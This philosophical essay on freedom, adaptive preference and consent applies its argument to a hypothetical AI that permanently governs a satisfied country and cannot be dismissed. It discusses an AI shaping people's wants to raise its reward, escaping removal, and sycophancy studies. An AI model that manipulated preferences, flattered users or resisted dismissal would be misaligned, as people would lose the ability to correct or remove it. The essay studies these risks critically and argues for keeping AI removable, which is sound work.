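Philosophers who distinguish *negative* freedom, the absence of obstacles, from *positive* freedom, control over one's own life, may suspect that all this misses what is most disturbing about Viktor, which is that the cell has changed what he wants. John Christman has argued since 1991 that positive freedom depends on how a person's desires were formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a Muslim woman who wants to follow her family's strict doctrines. She is positively unfree if others implanted the desire through indoctrination, manipulation or deceit. She is positively free if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them rationally. It makes no difference whether the life she wants is subservient.

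Christman's condition avoids a danger that worried Berlin. If freedom means obeying one's true, rational self, a ruler who claims to know what that self wants can coerce people and say he is freeing them. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Because Christman doesn't say what a free person must want, nobody can make the woman freer by forcing her to live differently.

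A government could still do much to promote Christman's ideal by paying for public education or subsidising ways of life that would otherwise disappear, so that people have real options to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the liberal objection that this would use money the people concerned might have chosen to spend differently. Some liberals want the state to take adults' choices at face value, and would make an exception only for the education of children.

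Viktor fails Christman's condition because he formed his wish to stay when he could do nothing else. If the dictator falls and the new government opens the prison, Viktor may ask to go back. He has regained his negative freedom, since nothing stops him from going into the city, but he is still acting on the wish that his imprisonment produced. Hugo knew the city, could have stayed there and thought it over, so he is positively free in wanting the monastery, but he lacks negative freedom because he can't get out. The history of a desire therefore bears on whether it is the person's own, which is a question about his autonomy, but not on whether he is free to leave.

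### The man who woke up at sea

Even if Viktor and Hugo are unfree, someone might defend their jailers by saying that the prisoners agree to stay. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume considered a similar claim about governments, held by some philosophers, that people who go on living in a country have tacitly consented to obey its ruler. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

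Suppose the man wakes up and finds he likes the sea. He gets on with the crew, admires the captain and would not go ashore if he could. His staying is still no evidence of whether he consents, since he would have stayed even if he had hated every hour. His liking for the voyage isn't consent either, any more than Ana's love of the garden was.

It would be different if the ship called at a port and the captain told him he could get off, offered him the fare home and explained what the rest of the voyage involved. If he then signed on, he would have consented. He would know what he was agreeing to and could refuse without ruin, and both men would understand his signature as permission. That permission would cover orders about the sails but not flogging.

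Hume adds that a person can consent tacitly only if he imagines that the matter depends on his choice. Most people, Hume says, believe that they owe allegiance to their prince by birth, and it would be absurd to infer that they chose something they think was never up to them. This is a problem for anyone who defends a hierarchy by citing its most devoted members, because the more firmly they believe that its authority never depended on them, the weaker the case that they consented to it. A wife who believes that God gave her husband authority over her may obey him gladly, but on her own view she can't have given him that authority, because he already had it.

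Hume thought people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, and he was not trying to show that governments are illegitimate. Likewise, a captain in a storm may be entitled to give orders to a man who never signed on. The absence of consent therefore removes one justification for authority but not the others. Those others give less support to Viktor's dictator or a Victorian husband, since it is hard to think of any emergency that requires either of them to have his powers.

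Mill traced how the bride's "yes" became a formality. The political theorist Carole Pateman argues in *Women and Consent* (1980) that the problem goes beyond weddings. Philosophers who based government on consent mostly thought women were incapable of giving it, while law and custom presented women as always consenting and treated their refusals as agreement. Her examples include the treatment of rape. The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent that she could not retract. English courts followed the rule until 1991. Under such a rule, a wife's agreement to sex makes no legal difference, because the law treats her as consenting even when she refuses.

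A person can consent even when her refusal would not have been respected. Suppose Ana sincerely invites a friend in, not knowing that he would have pushed past her if she had said no. Her invitation is still valid, and he doesn't trespass by accepting it, though he is a worse friend than she thinks. But he can't treat it as permission to come in whenever he likes, and it does nothing to justify his readiness to force the door. Likewise, a contented wife might consent to many things her husband does but never to his power to do them without asking.

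### When the power produces the belief

So far nobody has offered the contented person a reason to accept the power over her. Rulers usually offer one, and many subjects believe it. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, thought that a state owes each of its subjects a justification for its power, and that its ability to coerce them is not one. In *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, an essay published after his death in 2003, he adds the *critical theory principle*. Under this principle, a subject's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance.

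If the dictator keeps Viktor in solitary confinement and plays him speeches about the need for prisons until he believes them, the dictator can't cite Viktor's agreement to justify imprisoning him. Kicking a man until he says he deserves it is a cruder version of the same thing. The principle explains what is wrong in both cases, and it applies even if Viktor's belief is sincere.

Dismissing a belief because the power it supports helped to produce it seems to discredit nearly everyone else's beliefs too. Most democracies compel children to go to school, where teachers tell them that democracy is a good form of government. When the children grow up and agree, the government they endorse has helped to produce their agreement. This did not trouble the German philosopher Fichte, whom Berlin quotes as saying that compulsion is also a kind of education, and that a pupil "will later recognize the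 reasons for what I am doing now". Berlin thought that this reasoning, applied to adults, leads straight to despotism. But parents rely on it, and a child whom nobody had taught anything couldn't judge a government either.

Williams recognized the difficulty and said that a good deal depends on what counts as "produced by" coercive power. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he proposes asking whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose a serf believes that God appointed his lord, only because the chaplain told him so. He then learns that the lord chooses the chaplains and dismisses any who preach otherwise. The chaplain would have said the same whatever God had done, so his word no longer gives the serf a reason for the belief. By contrast, a citizen who came to favour democracy through her schooling may learn that the state paid for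 her textbook. She can look at how countries without elections have fared, read people who think democracy a mistake, and find that she still prefers it for reasons that don't depend on her schooling.

The test isn't reliable on its own. If the chaplain also taught the serf that doubting chaplains is a sin, the serf may learn how he came by his belief and hold it more firmly, just as the Deferential Wife would probably approve of her own deference. So we also need to ask whether he could have heard the other side and changed his mind without suffering for it. A state that runs the schools does better by this standard if it allows people to criticise them than if it jails the critics. No state meets the standard perfectly, and the acceptance of the governed is stronger evidence in some countries than in others.

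The principle meets a further objection when applied to marriage. A Victorian husband could truthfully say that he had never taught his wife anything, and that she had learned her duty from her mother before he met her. If the power at issue is his own, it didn't produce her acceptance. But he had that power only because the law gave it to every husband, so the whole arrangement needs justifying, and on Mill's account it had formed her mother's opinions as well as hers. This seems the right way to apply the principle, but it makes the principle harder to use, because there may be no particular decision about teaching to point to, and somebody has to show how the arrangement shaped what girls believed.

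Even then, Williams's principle only removes a piece of evidence for the justification. The justification could still be correct, since a dictator might force people to believe something true. The principle also doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the person whose acceptance it discounts.

Hugo passes the tests that Viktor fails. He is satisfied, and his desire to live in the monastery is his own by Christman's standard. When he joined, he knowingly promised to obey the abbot under the house's rule, which allows any monk to leave. The abbot's lock, to which Hugo never consented, takes away that freedom. A sailor who signed on at the port and now hates the voyage is in nearly the opposite position.

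| | Satisfied | Desire autonomous | Free to leave | Consented to the confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor in his cell | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hugo behind the locked gate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The sailor, wishing he were at home | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The lock does no harm to Hugo's happiness, as the abbot might point out. But if Hugo found out about it, he could reasonably be angry, even if he had been planning to stay until he died, because the abbot had made a decision that Hugo had kept the right to make himself.

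## A satisfied population under a benevolent AI

The abbot took a decision away from Hugo without making him any less happy. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a ruler who does this to a whole nation and governs it well. He was answering the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot.

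Mill first objects that no despot could know enough. The despot would need correct and detailed reports on every branch of the administration in every district, and he has only twenty-four hours a day. Even if somebody solved this difficulty, Mill says, the country would have one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of "a mentally passive people".

Mill expects the people to become passive because their opinions on public affairs make no difference. Few people take the trouble to think when their thinking can have no effect, or train for work that nobody will let them do. They may still be satisfied, but he admires only one kind of contentment, "an ability to do cheerfully without what cannot be had". He thinks this comes most naturally to people who are trying to improve their own lot or somebody else's. He does not admire contentment that comes from having no wish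 to improve anything.

Mill's prediction is only partly convincing. Millions of people play chess although computers have long played it better, so people will think hard without any practical purpose. But Mill was writing about public affairs, and far fewer people study drainage or pensions for fun.

Mill's objection that a despot has only twenty-four hours a day to oversee every district would not apply to an AI system that could attend to all of them at once. Suppose a country of five million people handed its government to such a system forty years ago. The hospitals are excellent, nobody is poor, and the system hardly ever interferes with anyone. In surveys, 95% of the people say they are satisfied. Nobody can dismiss the system or overrule it.

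### Pets of a kind owner

In 2023 Robert Sparrow used Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination to argue that people in roughly this position would be unfree. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human beings in almost every kind of thinking, have tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that even a pet with the run of the house has it only as long as its owner allows.

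Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. On this view, a friendly AI that interfered with people only in their own interests would still leave them unfree, as a benevolent dictator would. It would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and then carry it out. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for doing this. But citizens can ultimately restrain a government because they can overthrow it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

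Suppose the AI's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow says that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with the limit would count as a real agent. Permanently fixing the AI's motives would also make permanent any mistake in them about people's interests.

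The last point is strong whatever one thinks of freedom. The rest of this reply returns to the dispute about Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who could rule his neighbours but almost certainly never will. Anyone who thinks the neighbours have lost no freedom will say the same about people living under an AI with a reliable guarantee. But the giant leaves his neighbours to run their own affairs, unlike the system in the satisfied country.

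Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the *eyeball test*, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it as dogs and cats try to please us, and plan their lives around how it might react. He takes the test to show whether people feel dominated. It also shows whether they *are* dominated, if people generally have an accurate sense of their relationships.

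This assumption fails in the satisfied country, where people are not afraid and do not flatter the system, so they would pass the test. Sparrow can still call them dominated, but he can no longer rely on their feelings to detect it. He has to ask what would happen if they refused something, which is hard to find out because nobody does.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Mill thought that a good despot who allowed a free press would sooner or later find public opinion against him. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he did not, he would have to suppress the opposition or live in permanent conflict with his people. This argument assumes that opinion forms independently of the despot. An AI system that taught every child, selected the news and talked privately with each citizen might never face such opposition.

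Men had similar power over girls in Mill's account of marriage, but they used it through many parents, teachers and moralists, and girls could talk to each other unobserved. James Scott allowed that subordinates might sincerely accept a social order if they had no time away from the powerful. Citizens who confided their doubts to the AI that governed them would have very little time away from it.

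Pettit requires power to follow people's interests as they judge them. This requirement is a weaker guarantee when an AI can shape what people want, because the AI can meet it either by doing what they want or by getting them to want what it does. The second can result from the way the system learns, without anyone intending it.

Engineers usually train an AI system to get a high score from a *reward function*, a rule that stands for what people want, and they usually assume that this rule stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which the rule can change and the system's own actions can change it. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea and scores it at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and scores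 every further helping at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a five-day version comes out like this:

| Whose wants count | Conspiracy theories every day | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants on each day | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob's wants at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob's wants at the end | 500 | 0 |

Two of the three methods would have the AI turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that the first method resembles how recommender systems learn to maximise clicks over time. They compare the third to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it.

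Elster's argument about the bridge has the same structure. Closing the bridge scored higher than keeping it open when we counted what people wanted in each year. By the wants they had when it closed, each person would get 60 points over twenty years with the bridge closed and 120 with it open. By the wants they have after adapting, each would get 160 with it closed and 100 with it open. Closing the bridge is therefore worse only by their original wants.

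A long-lived ruler has more reason to change people than a short-lived one. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can have only two sets of wants and cannot return to the first. If the person would get a higher average score in the long run after the change, then a system that plans far enough ahead, and scores each day by the wants he has that day, will always do best by changing him, because his initial unhappiness matters less as the years go by. Planning only for the present is also unsafe, since misleading headlines get clicks today but lose readers' trust later.

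A system that goes only by what people wanted before it influenced them can work against them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrived, it would keep him one, and win him back if he ever began to doubt. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. The system would make him a poet and keep him at it. In the satisfied country, it would bind people to what their grandparents wanted.

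The scores also don't show whether the influence was good. A child might hate reading lessons at first and love reading afterwards, and produce exactly the same numbers as Bob. Most of us approve of the lessons but not of the conspiracy theories, so we must be judging by something that isn't in the table. Carroll and colleagues accept that mathematics alone may not identify the right standard. They compared eight standards and found that each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would think it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing.

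This standard would be even harder to apply to a government. After forty years, if it did nothing, the hospitals would stop, and almost any policy would look better than that. The comparison would have to be with another government the country could have had, and people could reasonably disagree about which one.

### Limits on shaping people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they propose limits on how the systems may do so. One limit is on how far people's preferences may move from what they would have been under some baseline, such as a world without the system or, in teaching, a human tutor.

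Suppose we could measure, out of 100, how much the people of the satisfied country value running their own affairs. The score would have stayed at 80 without the system, but with it the score falls by one point a year. If the gap between the two scores may not exceed five points, the system breaches the limit in the sixth year. A second limit applies to the sum of the yearly gaps, so that a small gap that lasts a long time also counts. After ten years that sum would be 55.

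Nobody can observe the country as it would have been without the system, so someone has to estimate the 80. If the system makes the estimate, it can hide most of its influence by putting the figure at 72. The limit can therefore restrain the system only if someone else makes the estimate.

Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The satisfied country passes this test easily, and would pass it more easily the more thoroughly the system had shaped its people. Their other limits might still catch the problem, since the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate and must keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

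They allow an exception that matters for the wives Mill described. They say that keeping preferences close to the baseline is the wrong policy where existing preferences contain harms such as discrimination or addiction, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve people's agency. That seems right, since an AI assistant in 1860 should not have protected girls' belief in obedience from every outside influence. But the policy would hardly limit a ruling system that could decide for itself when the exception applied.

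Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped to create. On this view, satisfying such a want does not benefit a person in the same way as a commitment she made with good information, endorses on reflection and can still revise. Ruan would ask whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their aims, and have a part in governing the systems that shape their lives. Gains elsewhere, such as good hospitals, should not automatically make up for falling below a basic minimum.

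This distinction needs care, because parents and novels also create wants, and nobody thinks those wants are worthless. Its most useful part is the condition that a person can still revise the commitment. Officials can check whether she can do so now, without reconstructing how she formed it. Amy the tennis player would meet this condition, but the people of the satisfied country would not, at least for their commitment to their government.

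### What users of AI assistants like

No AI system governs a country, but two studies from 2026 tested whether people's satisfaction with AI assistants reliably indicates how the assistants affect them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

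The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values.

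This pattern fits Sen's argument about the widows. A person who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to rate the conversation poorly. The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified those cases partly by looking for users who said they regretted what they had done.

The study has other limits. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

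Some users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role play. These users defer to an assistant that cannot fine them or lock them up, and they can close the conversation. The citizens of the satisfied country may never defer to anybody, yet they live under a power they cannot escape.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 American adults discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were more likely than the others to say that the assistant they chose had understood them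 best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

These people had tried all three options, like the judges Mill relied on to rank pleasures, and a small majority preferred the flatterer. But each assistant had only three turns, too few to show what constant agreement does to a person. In a longer study, the same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three kinds of assistant or to none. Those with an assistant talked to it twelve times over three weeks. People whose assistant always agreed with them ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask their friends and family.

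The effects were small, and the researchers had told a 2024 model to agree with people, so the results do not show how today's assistants behave by default. The participants could also stop whenever they liked. But the two studies suggest that people can approve of an assistant for reasons that have little to do with whether it serves them well. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style will probably not be enough to solve the problem. For the same reason, a system that learned from approval could drift towards flattery even if everyone was free to leave.

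### Ninety-five per cent satisfied

The questions raised about contented wives and slaves also apply to the satisfied country. Its AI system has never punished anyone for complaining, so people have little reason to pretend. They could still be falsifying their preferences, since they depend on the system for medical treatment and it runs the surveys, but most of the 95% who report being satisfied probably mean it.

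It is harder to find out what produced their satisfaction. They may like the hospitals, they may have adapted to having no alternative, or the system may have taught them to be satisfied. People over sixty can remember the old government, but they have had forty years to adapt. A better test, if the system permitted it, would be to return some randomly chosen districts to self-government for ten years and let people move freely between them and the rest. If people who had lived under both kept preferring the system wherever they were living, that would be good evidence in its favour.

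Critics find it hardest to show that the satisfaction is bad for people. Khader looks for a basic good that a person lacks, as Rekha lacked food, but people under this AI have plenty of food and good doctors. Nussbaum's list includes control over one's political surroundings, but a citizen might ask why she needs this if everything is going well. Mill would answer that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for them, and that people who decide nothing do not develop. The first answer is much weaker if the AI really is reliable. The second depends on a view of the good life that some citizens may not share.

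The case against the system therefore depends mainly on freedom and consent. The citizens are about as free as anyone has ever been on Berlin's account, but on Pettit's they are unfree regardless of how they feel.

A defender can say that deferring to the system is often reasonable. Suppose Lena has a heart condition. Her doctors would choose the right treatment 80 times in 100, and the system would choose it 95 times. If she wants to recover, she should follow the system's advice, and she gives up very little if she can change her mind. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deferring is not disempowering in itself, but becomes so when it leads people to form false beliefs or act against their values.

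This argument works better for choosing means than for choosing ends, because nobody can give a success rate for deciding whether to have children or how much of a budget should go to the old rather than the young. The argument also requires that Lena learned the figure of 95 from somebody other than the system.

The defender can also point out that human governments dominate people. If the country had corrupt ministers and rigged elections forty years ago, its citizens did not lose much freedom when the system took over. That may justify the change, but not making it permanent.

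Overriding satisfied people is also a way of ruling them. Suppose a few reformers switch the system off although 95% of the people want to keep it. They would be using unchecked power over five million people for those people's own good, which is what they object to in the system. They could reply that the system produced the satisfaction, but their own convictions also have causes, and as Enoch says of choices shaped by injustice, such an origin is no reason *for* interfering.

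Switching off the system would take it away from everyone, including those who want it, whereas Mill's reforms left a wife free to obey her husband. It would be better to give people the options they lack, as Breakey would open the bridge without forcing the farmers to cross it. The majority can accept the system's authority for themselves, but not for the 5% who object. Those who object are entitled to a way out, but not to shut the system down for everyone else.

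Even a reform that keeps the system removable could meet resistance. If the majority did not want to pay for hospitals that could run without the system, the reformers would have to persuade or overrule them. Many constitutions protect courts and elections from a majority that has tired of them, on the grounds that later majorities may need them. Reformers could defend keeping the system removable on similar grounds.

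### What would make consent credible

Being satisfied with the AI's rule is not the same as consenting to it. Citizens might also say that they agree to it, but their agreement would be credible only if they could have refused and had drawn on some source of information other than the AI.

They would need a workable way to leave the system. An individual could leave if she could live decently in a district outside its control. The whole nation could leave only if it had enough doctors, engineers and administrators who could work without it. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when people give up navigating by the stars and use GPS. Losing the ability to run a hospital is different if people need that ability to dismiss the system. Citizens who could vote the system out only by closing their hospitals would be in much the same position as Hume's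 passenger.

They would also need the power to contest particular decisions. A court or parliament might have formal authority to overrule the system but never use it. If the system has never lost a dispute, an outsider cannot tell whether it has always been right or the court doesn't work. There would be better evidence that the court works if it had sometimes ruled against the system and the system had complied.

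Independent information is a further condition. If the system chooses the news, writes the schoolbooks and reports on its own performance, people who accept its authority are relying on what it told them. By Williams's principle, their acceptance does not count if the system's own power produced it. The citizens would need journalists and statisticians whom the system could not dismiss. They might also check the system's figures with other AI systems that it did not control.

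The last condition is about when people consent. Suppose 55% voted for the system before it took power and 95% would vote for it now. The earlier vote is better evidence of consent, because the system had not yet influenced the voters, but worse evidence of whether the system governs well, because nobody had tried it. One answer is to begin with a fixed term, after which the system loses its powers unless people vote to renew them. Until then, independent monitors could enforce the kind of limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose. The system would have influenced people somewhat by the second vote, but they would know what they were voting for and still have the means to refuse.

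Nobody born under the system can consent before it has shaped them. Hume similarly objected that basing government on an original contract assumes that fathers can bind their remote descendants. Later generations must rely on the other conditions, particularly schools and newspapers that the system does not run.

If Sparrow is right that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to remove it, people can exit its rule only as long as it lets them. They could consent to that rule once and for all beforehand, but this would be much closer to the slavery contract that Mill thought the law should not enforce than to a patient's consent before an anaesthetic, since the patient agrees to one operation and wakes up afterwards.

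People can credibly consent to an AI system they can dismiss, but it is doubtful whether they can do so if they have no power to dismiss it. By Mill's reasoning, a system that had to yield to the people and could be dismissed would no longer be a despot. It would be more like a very able civil servant, and a 95% satisfaction rate would be a good reason to keep it.
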